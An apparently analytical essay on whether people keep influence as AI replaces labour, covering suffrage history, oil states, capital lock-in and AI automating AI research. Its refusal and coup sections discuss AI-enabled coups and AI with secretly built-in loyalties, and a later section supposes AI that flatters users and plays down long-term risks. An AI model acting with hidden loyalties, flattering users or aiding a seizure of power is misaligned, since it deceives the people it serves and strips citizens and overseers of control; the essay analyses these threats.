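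The example also shows how a group can turn temporary leverage into a lasting right, since people kept the vote after the dangerous years in which they won it. That should encourage anyone who hopes to protect human influence before AI removes the need for people. But the vote has never had to survive a permanent loss of leverage, because an elite that abolished elections in a quiet year would still have faced strikes, tax revolts and mutinies later.

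However, fear of revolution cannot fully explain why governments extended the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after mass petitions, though there was no prospect of women starting a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) circulated a correction to their paper, so the details of the original deserve some caution.

### What oil does to governments

A government with plenty of oil needs less from its citizens than one that depends on their taxes. If implicit alignment matters, we would expect oil states to be less democratic than others.

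Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He found that states more dependent on oil exports were more authoritarian, after allowing for other factors, and that the pattern also held outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: oil money lets rulers use low taxes and high spending to buy off demands for a say, it pays for security forces, and it lets a country grow rich without the industrial and service jobs in which people learn to organise. AI revenue could plausibly have all three effects.

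But countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways, such as colonial history and neighbours. So Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *A Reappraisal of the Resource Curse*, compared each country with itself over time. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic, or democratise less fully, as it grows more dependent on oil. They used historical records going back to before countries became major producers, and found no such association.

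Andersen and Ross argued in 2014 that Haber and Menaldo's own evidence does show a negative relationship between oil and democracy, but only after governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s and took control of the income. Kristopher Ramsay tried to isolate the effect of oil income by using natural disasters that moved the world oil price, and he also found that more oil income meant less democracy. The evidence suggests that oil can weaken democracy when rulers control the money, but that having oil does little by itself.

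On that reading, much would depend on who received the income from AI. A state that owned the country's AI would resemble one with a national oil company, whereas a state that had to collect taxes from several rival AI firms would still need the cooperation of some people, though not of most citizens.

Latin America shows that revenue from elsewhere can even help democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports a finding by the political scientist Thad Dunning that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their peers, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. This may be because the rich resist democracy for fear that voters will tax them, and oil money lets a government spend on the poor without taxing the rich. If AI made an economy vastly richer, its owners could give everyone a comfortable income at little cost to themselves,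 and might fear elections less.

The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on health care, schooling and public-sector jobs for citizens who have very little say over them. This suggests that a state can look after people without giving them much influence, a situation much closer to relative disempowerment than to absolute disempowerment. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their states do not need them, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

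Norway is the usual counterexample because it has a great deal of oil and a secure democracy. It had universal suffrage by 1913 and found its first major oil field in 1969, so strong institutions were already in place to decide how to use the money. This is good evidence that democratic institutions can survive a windfall. But the Norwegian government still needs its people, since most adults work and ordinary taxes pay for most of the state budget. No oil state has come close to doing without human labour, so none of them is evidence of what happens when a government does not need people.

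### Migrant workers and pensioners

The Gulf states also show that being needed is not enough to give people influence. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work there but have almost no political power. These economies would stop functioning if all the foreign workers left, but employers can replace any individual worker and the state can deport them.

Pensioners are in the opposite position. Few of them work, but politicians court them. Britain's state pension rises each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%, and at the 2024 election both main parties promised to keep this rule. Kulveit has to explain why societies are so generous to people they don't need.

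One explanation from commenters on his essay is that working people love their parents and children and will pay to support them. A more cynical one is that rulers give citizens whatever serves the rulers' own interests, so a country that needs skilled workers gets schools and roads, while one with gold near its ports may get neither. These explanations don't account for why pensioners do so well compared with other people who don't work. Part of the reason is surely that pensioners vote and that most workers expect to be pensioners one day.

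Pensioners show that people can keep influence after they stop working, because political rights can protect those with little economic leverage. But society still depends on human workers, who have parents, expect to grow old and would not tolerate a government that cancelled their pensions. If everybody became a pensioner, there would be no workers left to protect the pensions. The generations might still care about each other, but the state would no longer need their cooperation.

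### Refusal

Gulf migrants lack the ability to refuse together. Refusal is worth separating from usefulness because it can fail even when people are useful, and because a few people in the right positions can sometimes stop a system by refusing.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the right to do. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had formal influence, but the staff had more effective influence because they were hard to replace, nearly all of them signed, and they could move to Microsoft.

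The letter saved a chief executive's job, and many of the people who signed it had a financial interest in the company, so it does not show that staff will use their leverage for the public. The same letter would not work at a company whose AI could continue the research without the staff. They could still embarrass the company or reveal its secrets, but their departure would hardly slow it down. Later appeals, such as the July 2026 staff letter "Pacing the Frontier", should also be judged by how much the company would lose if the signatories left. If it would lose little, the appeal can work only by persuading someone who does have influence.

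Jedlička expects far more resistance than Kulveit and colleagues do. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. Today's resistance includes hunger strikes, attempts to poison AI training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which sought limits on the use of AI. He adds that AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers earlier machines displaced.

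His examples are good evidence that people will resist, but weaker evidence that they will win. By his own account, the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters did win rules on AI, but studios still needed them to write scripts. Resistance will probably be most effective while AI can do much of people's work but not all of it.

The same goes for resistance to a seizure of power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove one of the oldest obstacles to a coup, its leaders' need for many other people. Soldiers have to occupy buildings and officials have to keep ministries running. Any of these people may refuse, but AI soldiers and officials that obeyed their leader would not. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup collapsed after commanders of an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament.

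If a coup needs 100 people and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the probability that all of them go along is about 0.6%. If it needs only ten, the probability is about 60%. This calculation is rough, because a soldier who sees others refuse is more likely to refuse himself, and because a plotter can often replace the first few who refuse. Still, reducing the number of people who must consent removes many chances for the plan to fail.

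Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI that is openly loyal to a head of state or a company's chief executive, AI with secret loyalties that someone built into it, and a small group having sole access to the most capable systems. All three dangers remain even on the generous assumption that AI does what it is told, and its obedience makes them worse.

AI could also make coups harder. If developers trained military AI to refuse illegal orders, and outsiders could check that they had done so, a plotter might face an army that reliably upheld the constitution. But copies of the same system would tend to refuse or obey together, unlike human soldiers, who decide more or less individually whether to fire. Whoever trained the system would largely have determined its choice in advance.

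### Whether anybody stays in charge

Kulveit and colleagues fear that all humans could lose their influence, whereas a coup would leave at least one person with enormous influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disagrees most with this fear. It accepts that governments may stop caring about citizens who don't work, but argues that this would concentrate power in a few owners, executives and officials. If their AI is truthful and does what they want, it will warn them that they are about to lose control. There are only a few dozen of these people, they deal with each other repeatedly, and all of them would want to prevent the loss. The paper guesses that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

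Kulveit replies that this misunderstands how large organisations work. The person nominally in charge of a state or corporation often serves it more than they control it, and AI would serve the institution. One of his co-authors adds that leaders may knowingly give up the long-term future, for example by accepting a century of wealth and power after which their AI does as it pleases. Once some leaders accept such bargains, their rivals have to do the same or fall behind. Leaders who wanted to stop the race together would also have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and there is no obvious way to do that.

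The critic has the stronger argument if AI really does what particular people tell it. Competition can force a chief executive to automate the company, but it is hard to see why it would force her to give up the ability to change the AI's instructions, unless checking them became so slow or difficult that she stopped trying. The critic also offers a version of the argument that seems more plausible, in which about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers, who choose AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. As a result, people hand over more and more to AI without wanting to hear where it leads. This version requires AI to be somewhat untruthful. Still, the critic's objection can show at most that somebody stays in charge, which would do little to help everyone else.

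### Votes and elected office

Ordinary people would still have their votes, but elections would give them effective influence only if the losers left office and the winners could change what the state does.

Leaders who lose elections leave office today partly because officials and soldiers would refuse to help them stay. If AI did those jobs, whether they left would depend on which orders the AI accepted as lawful. A well-designed system might protect elections better than people do, but a badly designed one would let the person instructing it ignore the result.

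The winners face the problem Aghion and Tirole described, with AI as the subordinate. A minister who receives a 900-page bill, a summary of it and an answer to each of her questions, all written by AI, may find no reason to change anything. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could become permanent. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive next to AI, so institutions reduce it. People then lose the skill to deliberate and can no longer challenge what AI decides, which makes the change irreversible.

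Each step is possible but not inevitable. Parliaments already depend on specialists to draft laws that most members could not write, yet they still reverse policies when governments change. They can do this because rival experts are available and voters notice the results. A minister could likewise ask a second AI, built by another company, to criticize a bill drafted by the first, though she would still have to judge between them.

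In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would make public procurement free of corruption. Albanian ministers have to be human adults, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", so in law Diella was closer to a government project under Rama than to a member of the cabinet. In October, Rama announced that Diella would have 83 "children", assistants that would follow debates for his party's members of parliament and advise them on how to respond. In December a court placed the head of the state agency that had built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

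Diella shows that a title is a poor guide to who has influence, though it shows very little about whether AI can govern. Rama could change the system or switch it off, and the agency's staff decided how it worked, so if people around it were rigging tenders, an impartial system would not have made procurement honest. The assistants for members of parliament may matter more in the long run. If a party leader's office controls the AI that summarizes debates for members and suggests what to say about them, the leader gains influence over the members even though they keep their votes.

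Kulveit uses the British monarchy to show that an office can outlast its power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from offices that collected customs in the thirteenth century, when the king had a real say in what they took and how he spent it, but today he has essentially none. Critics answer that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. Some kings fought and lost, and later ones accepted a reduced role because they knew what might happen if they fought. In a world of labour-replacing AI, voters would be in a similar position to those later kings. They could keep the ceremonies of government but would have a poor chance of winning a fight over what it does.

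He also poses a dilemma about government AI. If it serves the state in general, elected leaders will end up approving whatever it produces, but if it serves a particular leader, a republic turns into a personal dictatorship. AI could instead follow the same rule as a good civil servant today, who follows lawful instructions from whoever currently holds office and refuses unlawful ones, with courts settling disputes about which are lawful. Elected officials would then still have effective influence, provided that legislators could change the AI's instructions and find out whether it had followed them.

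### Using leverage while people still have it

Optimists hope that AI will strengthen citizens before it makes them unnecessary. A truthful AI adviser could tell a voter what a bill would do to her, find the 10,000 others with the same complaint and help them act together. Many groups large enough to change an outcome fail to do so because their members don't have time to organise. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* distinguishes AI that extends a person's abilities, like prosthetic legs, from AI that acts on its own, like a sedan chair carried by others.

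According to the original paper, it is doubtful that everyone will get such an adviser, because companies and governments build AI and will shape what it is loyal to. Even a loyal adviser can help workers organise a strike but can't make the strike put pressure on employers if nobody needs the work. Governments and employers would have advisers too, and could use them to spot a protest before it started. Better information and organisation would therefore help people most while others still need something they can withhold, or while institutions still respond to votes.

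*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the problem until later, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and better AI to help solve it. But if people lose leverage while they wait, they may no longer be able to fix the problem by the time they understand it. Irwin and colleagues argue instead that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

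They propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. Governments would collect it where customers use the AI rather than where companies host it, so countries without data centres would get revenue too. Cloud providers would check that AI companies reported usage honestly. The tax would raise money for the state but would not by itself secure citizens' influence over it, because a government that relied on token taxes, rather like one that relied on oil, would have less need to tax its citizens' work.

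Acemoglu and Robinson's account suggests bargaining for something more durable than payments. A government that does not need its citizens can easily repeal a citizens' dividend. It would have more trouble escaping a rule that military and administrative AI must ignore any order to cancel an election, if developers had built that rule into the systems and no single office could remove it. Such a rule is only as secure as the process for changing it, so people with leverage now would do well to use it to influence who may alter the AI's instructions and how many others have to agree.

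## Whether ownership fixes who has influence

People who own land, machines or companies can keep deciding how to use them after their own work has lost its value. Several writers fear that the distribution of wealth when AI replaces labour could determine who has influence for centuries. That would be a form of lock-in, a state in which the distribution of power or values becomes very hard to change.

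### A model in which shares never change

Christiano's 2014 argument starts from a model that he admits is wrong about the present. In it, this year's resources produce next year's, and whoever controls some of them controls what they produce. If all owners reinvest everything, total resources grow but each owner's share stays the same. If some spend part of their income, their shares shrink until the most patient owners have nearly everything, and then the shares stop changing. Someone who received 1% of the world's resources could hold that share for as long as they kept reinvesting.

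Wealth has not behaved like this in the past. Christiano thinks the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, for four reasons:

1. Owners can't choose the values of the next generation, so their heirs use the money for other ends.
2. Most of the world's income goes to wages, which owners of capital don't receive.
3. Governments tax large fortunes or confiscate them.
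4. Owners die, and the managers who take over rarely want exactly what they wanted.

To illustrate the second reason, suppose capital earns 30% of world income. An owner of 1% of capital then receives 0.3% of world income. If he has no other income and saves the same fraction as everyone else, he makes 0.3% of new investments while owning 1% of existing capital. Ignoring wear and tear, his share falls by about 38% each time the world's capital doubles, and after ten doublings he owns less than 0.01%. To keep his 1%, he would have to save more than three times the average fraction. If machines did all the work, he would receive 1% of world income and could keep his share by saving the average fraction.

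AI could weaken the first and fourth reasons together. An owner could leave his fortune to an AI manager that shares his aims and never dies. His children might still want different things, but he would not have to put them in charge. Two kinds of lock-in are possible. A family might keep its share for centuries while its aims changed with each generation, or a trust might pursue a dead founder's aims indefinitely. In the second case, no living person would have any influence over the trust's capital.

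Christiano's answer to taxation is less convincing. He suggests that AI systems may win political representation, and that if 1% of them shared an owner's values, politics would have no particular tendency to reduce the owner's share. But if machines could vote, people could buy votes by buying machines, so voters have an obvious reason to refuse. If only humans can vote and elections still have effect, they can tax the owner as they do now.

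### Turning money into results

In "Capital, AGI, and human ambition", Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, argues that AI would also increase what money can do. Today, a rich person who wants a rocket built or a theorem proved has to hire people who can do it. Unless she knows the field, she can't easily tell who is good. The best people are rare, and many care more about their mission or discipline than about money.

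Laine mentions Samuel Langley, whose well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane lost to the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop. He also cites Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX and fell far behind it. The Wright brothers are the better example, because a reader disputes that SpaceX, with its investors and development contracts, ever had less money than Blue Origin.

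AI would remove most of these obstacles. Once one AI system had made a breakthrough, anybody who could pay for the chips could run copies of it. Competition would keep the price low, and the system would have no competing mission of its own. Laine concedes that judging AI talent may remain hard, but people would need to find a good system only once. Money would then buy results more reliably, and talented people without money would have nothing scarce to offer.

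### The routes up

Laine describes how people without money or power have risen. In business, AI helps newcomers for now, because a small team can do more without hiring. But if AI can replace human labour, an investment fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without founders, unless the AI still needed someone to direct it. He expects human achievement in the hard sciences to end within a few years, because AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check.

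Thinkers such as Keynes and Hayek have some protection from AI competition, since people judge their ideas partly on moral grounds. But Laine suspects that ideologies have been powerful partly because genius is rare. If AI produced many good ideologies, no human's would stand out. Founders of new religions would face the same problem, while rising within an established religion is more like politics.

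War has not been a good route to great power since Napoleon, because modern armies need a large industrial base. Laine is unsure whether AI armies would make coups easier or harder on balance. He accepts that a rebel with cheap drones might defeat an established army, but doubts this would be an improvement.

He thinks political careers would last longest, because most voters probably want a human in office and politicians decide what AI may do. He adds that ambitious people with political skill might do better in a company or laboratory than in government, since they would face less competition there and AI could supply the expertise they lacked. He is probably right about political careers, but a minister who can't assess the bills AI writes for her would have little real influence.

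### Whether newcomers could still overtake the rich

One of Laine's critics points out that Roman emperors, medieval lords and Gilded Age industrialists all seemed secure until technology changed, which is a fair reason to doubt confident predictions that the social order will stop changing. But technology often unseated the powerful by making other people's skills valuable. It will not unseat established owners in this way if a newcomer's main advantage is AI that those owners can also buy.

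Outsiders might still gain influence through luck. Christiano replies that in an economy of machines, machines would also look for lucky opportunities, so somebody who owns 1% of the machines can expect to find about 1% of the opportunities.

Another critic expects value to move to whatever becomes scarce next. A pile of cash and a nuclear power station that supplies data centres might be worth the same today and very different amounts later. Some of the rich could therefore lose nearly everything, but the gains would go to others who already owned the assets that became scarce.

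A stronger objection comes from business. A reader of Laine's essay notes that Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had its own chips, data centres and wide distribution, yet fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google fell behind because the best people worked elsewhere, AI would solve its problem by doing the work of such people. But if its managers chose badly or feared for their existing business, extra AI workers would not help unless the managers took better advice. Large firms could still make mistakes that smaller ones exploit, though the smaller firms would also need a lot of capital, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

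Differences in patience would also change who owns what share of capital. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, and patient owners start with 1% of it. They reinvest nine-tenths of their income, while everyone else reinvests half. The patient owners' capital then grows by 18% a year and the rest by 10%, so they own half of all capital after about 65 years. This would be a large change in who has influence, but it can't help people who start with nothing to invest.

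### Whether the rich would pull further ahead

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or heavy redistribution interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, extra capital raised wages and lowered its own returns, because extra hammers are less useful when there aren't enough workers to use them. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, extra capital need not raise wages.

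The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth, and probably more so, because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in houses, which aren't used to make chips or robots. The highest recorded Gini coefficient for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

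The gap would then keep growing if the rich went on saving more and earning better returns. Private companies, which few ordinary investors can buy into, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. New founders have sometimes displaced old fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect that to stop when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that existing owners can buy. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, importing machines that make their workers more productive.

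Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up owning what. Someone who repeatedly stakes everything on an investment that is equally likely to triple the money or lose it has the highest average return but is almost certain to end up with nothing. Under the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, they would stake a quarter of their wealth each time, and it would typically grow by about 6% a round. With equal saving and opportunities, people who invest roughly this way eventually own almost everything.

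In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects that capital can take a larger share of income without taking all of it. For capital to keep growing faster than labour forever, each new machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and to persuade people to save. If newer models make AI hardware lose 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, the machine has to earn 33% of its value a year, however many machines already exist. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70% or 80%.

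That would make ownership shares shrink slowly instead of staying fixed. If capital's share of income were 80%, the owner of 1% in Christiano's example would lose about 13% of his share with each doubling of capital, compared with 38% today. Albrecht's condition is hard to meet, but his 33% figure depends on machines going out of date quickly. If technical progress slowed, machines would keep their value for longer and would not have to earn as much.

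### Whether ownership would survive

All of this assumes that owners keep what they own. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it odd to imagine AI with fantastic capabilities that still obeys humans and the property laws of 2025. Even if we assume that AI obeys humans, his doubt about property law still applies. Ownership gives people formal influence, but whether that influence is effective depends on who enforces their property rights. A government that polices with robots could take a fortune as easily as protect it.

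Kulveit expects people's share of capital to fall to roughly zero even without confiscation. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, he cites *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which argues that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, and that outsiders can't buy these through an index fund because they don't know enough about them. AI systems would know more and would end up owning the new capital. Obedient AI would presumably buy on behalf of its owners, so the wealth would go to whoever had the best-informed AI. This could still ruin most human investors.

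Governments could also redistribute wealth. Laine doubts that they will, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes all large past reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics. Trammell and Patel reply that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard and people tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They propose a steep global tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones.

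The tax would have to be global because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and he puts all new investment in the other country, it takes about a decade before he has twice as much there as in the country that raised its tax. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes less than a year. Taxing land avoids this problem, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so a land tax alone could not do much to limit inequality.

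Albrecht points out that people can respond even to a global tax by saving less. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, a 50% tax means a machine has to earn 8% to be worth building. Firms then build fewer machines, which lowers wages as long as workers still need machines to be productive. This is a good reason not to introduce a very high tax too early. This reason is much weaker once hardly anyone depends on wages, though the tax would still slow growth.

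### A small share of a much larger economy

In Silicon Valley, the fear of missing the last chance to get rich has become a joke about escaping the "permanent underclass". The blogger Scott Alexander mocks this fear in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. Because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, Alexander's worst case for his well-off readers is that each will own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

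In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Scott Alexander writes that if the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. Someone with no savings could then be as well off as today if charity and government together redistributed 1% of wealth. In the United States, they now redistribute about 27% of income. Alexander accepts that people who lose their jobs early may have a very bad time before the growth arrives, and he advises having savings to get through it.

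His calculation shows how cheaply everyone could be made comfortable, but it depends on stocks growing with the economy and on the rich or the state wanting to give, and either might not happen. Trammell and Patel warn that the largest gains may go to private companies and that share prices could fall even while dividends rise. One of Laine's readers replied to Alexander that generosity towards distant strangers depends on culture, which advanced AI could change in ways nobody can predict.

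Economic growth raises an owner's comfort more easily than her influence. World wealth is roughly $500 trillion, so a holding of $25,000 is one part in 20 billion, and that share stays the same if everything grows a hundredfold. Its owner could then buy far more research or medicine than today, but so could everyone else, and whatever she paid for might soon have happened without her. She could outbid no more people than before for something scarce, such as a stretch of coast or a majority of a company's shares. Alexander accepts that rule by a tiny group would be a serious threat to democracy and freedom, and argues that people should resist it instead of trying to get rich.

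*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) expresses more concern about relative shares, because more resources might buy a longer life. It criticises a scenario in which people receive claims on space resources and may sell them, which lets people who are wealthy on Earth buy permanent ownership of galaxies. Russia did something similar in the 1990s, when it gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

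The essay proposes a ban on selling these claims, much as the law already forbids people to sell their organs. It also suggests allocating only some resources at first and leaving the rest for later generations to distribute. The ban would freeze shares too, but at an equal level. Later rounds would make mistakes easier to correct, though people might try to gain more from them by making copies of themselves or raising many loyal descendants. Both proposals need an authority that the richest owners can't overrule.

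### With no capital, or with a little

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If their work lost its value, they would depend on what others chose to give them or what they could get by voting. A grant of capital would be harder for a government to take back than a yearly payment, especially if recipients could not sell it in a bad year. Trammell and Patel's subsidy for small inheritances could start with a "baby bonus" for every child, including those whose parents have nothing to leave.

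Modest savings give a person more protection against a bad transition, and Alexander's advice to have some money and spread the risk is sensible for that purpose. He thinks that going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune would add little but pride. Trammell and Patel recommend unusually risky investments as a way to gain a noticeable share of the world. They say that anyone who tries this will probably go bust, so a person who needs her savings to live on should not take that bet.

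Small owners would have little influence as shareholders even if they acted together, for example by having their pension funds vote as a block. The richest tenth of American households own 93% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, so if the other 90% pooled all of theirs, they would have only 7% of the votes at a shareholders' meeting. They would have about 90% of the votes in an election, so they have far more to gain from keeping elections effective than from anything they could do as shareholders.

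## Influence through directing AI

Even someone who owns a great deal of AI still has to direct it, and so does an elected government. People who direct AI may achieve far more than they could alone, but their influence depends heavily on which instructions they give.

### What an instruction settles

Someone directing AI can set a goal, choose which problem to work on, limit how the AI may solve it and decide how to judge success. Suppose a health minister tells an AI system to cut hospital waiting times. She has chosen that problem over others, such as cancer screening, but she hasn't said whose waits matter most, whether to shorten the average wait or the longest one, or how much the AI may spend. The AI could quickly lower the average by scheduling simple cases first and patients with complicated conditions last.

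Managers already have this problem with people. When English hospitals had a four-hour target for dealing with emergency patients, staff admitted or discharged an unusually large number just before the deadline. An obedient AI would also have to fill the gaps in its instructions. It might ask the minister, guess from her earlier decisions or fall back on habits from its training. In the last case, the developer influences who waits for surgery, perhaps without having thought about hospitals.

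A short instruction to an AI can determine where a great deal of effort goes. Suppose a minister asks an AI to shorten hospital waits. If she had asked for shorter waits in the courts, the AI would have put the same effort into a different part of the state. Her influence depends on how different the outcome would have been if she had asked for something else, and on what another minister would have asked for. If the polls would have pushed any minister to ask for shorter hospital waits, her choice made little difference, however faithfully the AI carried it out.

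Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how the company's staff receive broader instructions as they gain experience. A beginner might have to fix a broken export button, and later find out why a network slows down under heavy load, choosing her own method. The most senior people have to work out what the team should build next quarter. When a person gives instructions like these to AI, the broader they are, the less the person decides. Someone who asks AI what to build and then builds whatever it suggests has let the AI choose the goal.

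### How much more one person can do

A person with a good idea has usually needed money, colleagues and years of work to carry it out. AI can remove much of that need. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude, overseen by an engineer, made more than 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer guessed that the work would have taken a person four years. The company cites this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If so, the decision to have Claude do it made a real difference.

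Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, shows how far such gains can go. If a fraction h of the work keeps its old speed and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Suppose 5% of the work stays human. The whole job goes about 7 times faster if AI does the rest ten times faster, about 17 times faster if AI does it a hundred times faster, and 20 times faster if AI does it instantly. If AI did the rest instantly, a researcher who used to spend one day in twenty choosing what to do, and nineteen days doing it, could spend all twenty choosing. She could run twenty projects in the time one used to take, but no more unless she chose faster or let AI make some of the choices.

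The law also helps in interpreting claims about productivity. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. These numbers are compatible, because if AI made about half of the research process 12 times faster and didn't change the rest, the whole process would be about 1.9 times faster. The unchanged half might include waiting for experiments to run.

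This is only an illustration, because the two numbers have different baselines and people are poor judges of their own productivity. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but it's less clear that people have become better at judging their effect. When reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

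Code volume can overstate productivity gains. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic reported in its stock-market filing that average code volume per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times its 2024 level. In June, the company had warned that an earlier figure of eight times almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Demirer and colleagues also found that AI increased code changes much more than software releases.

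Greater output doesn't always bring greater influence. If a laboratory and its rivals all run twenty times as many projects, the rivals would soon have made most of its discoveries anyway. A director gains more influence by choosing work that others would neglect, such as a treatment for a rare disease or a tool that nobody can sell. Before AI, she might have failed to persuade enough skilled people to join her, but now she needs fewer of them or none.

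Anyone who directs AI also needs a way to pay for it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the median researcher there by AI use was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. At $600 a day, 250 working days would cost $150,000. Prices may fall, but for now people can direct AI on this scale only if they are rich or have a rich employer. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 100,000. Each of those 100 could have extraordinary influence, while the people they no longer needed to hire would have none over the company's work.

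### Evidence from AI research

AI companies have automated much of their own research, so their work is a good place to check whether people still direct AI. But almost all the evidence comes from the companies, and *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes their disclosures as patchy and voluntary.

Anthropic's staff wrote their own code until 2023. Chatbots then wrote short snippets for them to copy, and by 2026 agents were editing whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, while engineers direct them and review the work. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

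Anthropic expects people to move from writing code to reviewing it, and then towards setting the direction. It says people have an advantage "for now" in research taste, which is judgement about which problems to pursue, which results to trust and when to stop.

In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open problem of how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as it does when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies sell. Still, the agents did very well once they had a precise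 standard of success, which the health minister in the example never gave.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research session better than its researchers had. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course in a real session. Each model received only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model or the researcher chose better. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%.

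Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researchers had chosen badly, and a sensible suggestion will often beat a known mistake, so the result doesn't show that Claude now has better judgement than they do. As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of comparisons when people chose badly and 20% when they chose well, people would have to choose badly about two times in three for it to win half of all comparisons.

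The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. That is a small sample, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger. The test also covers only small steps within projects that people had already chosen.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

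By this definition, a person still supplies the prompt even when Claude "leads". Moving from AL3 to AL4 means that people give broader instructions and Claude decides more of what they leave open. The index therefore suggests that people are directing Claude less closely, but it doesn't measure how often Claude chooses the problem. Anthropic calculated the index from its own internal messages and documents.

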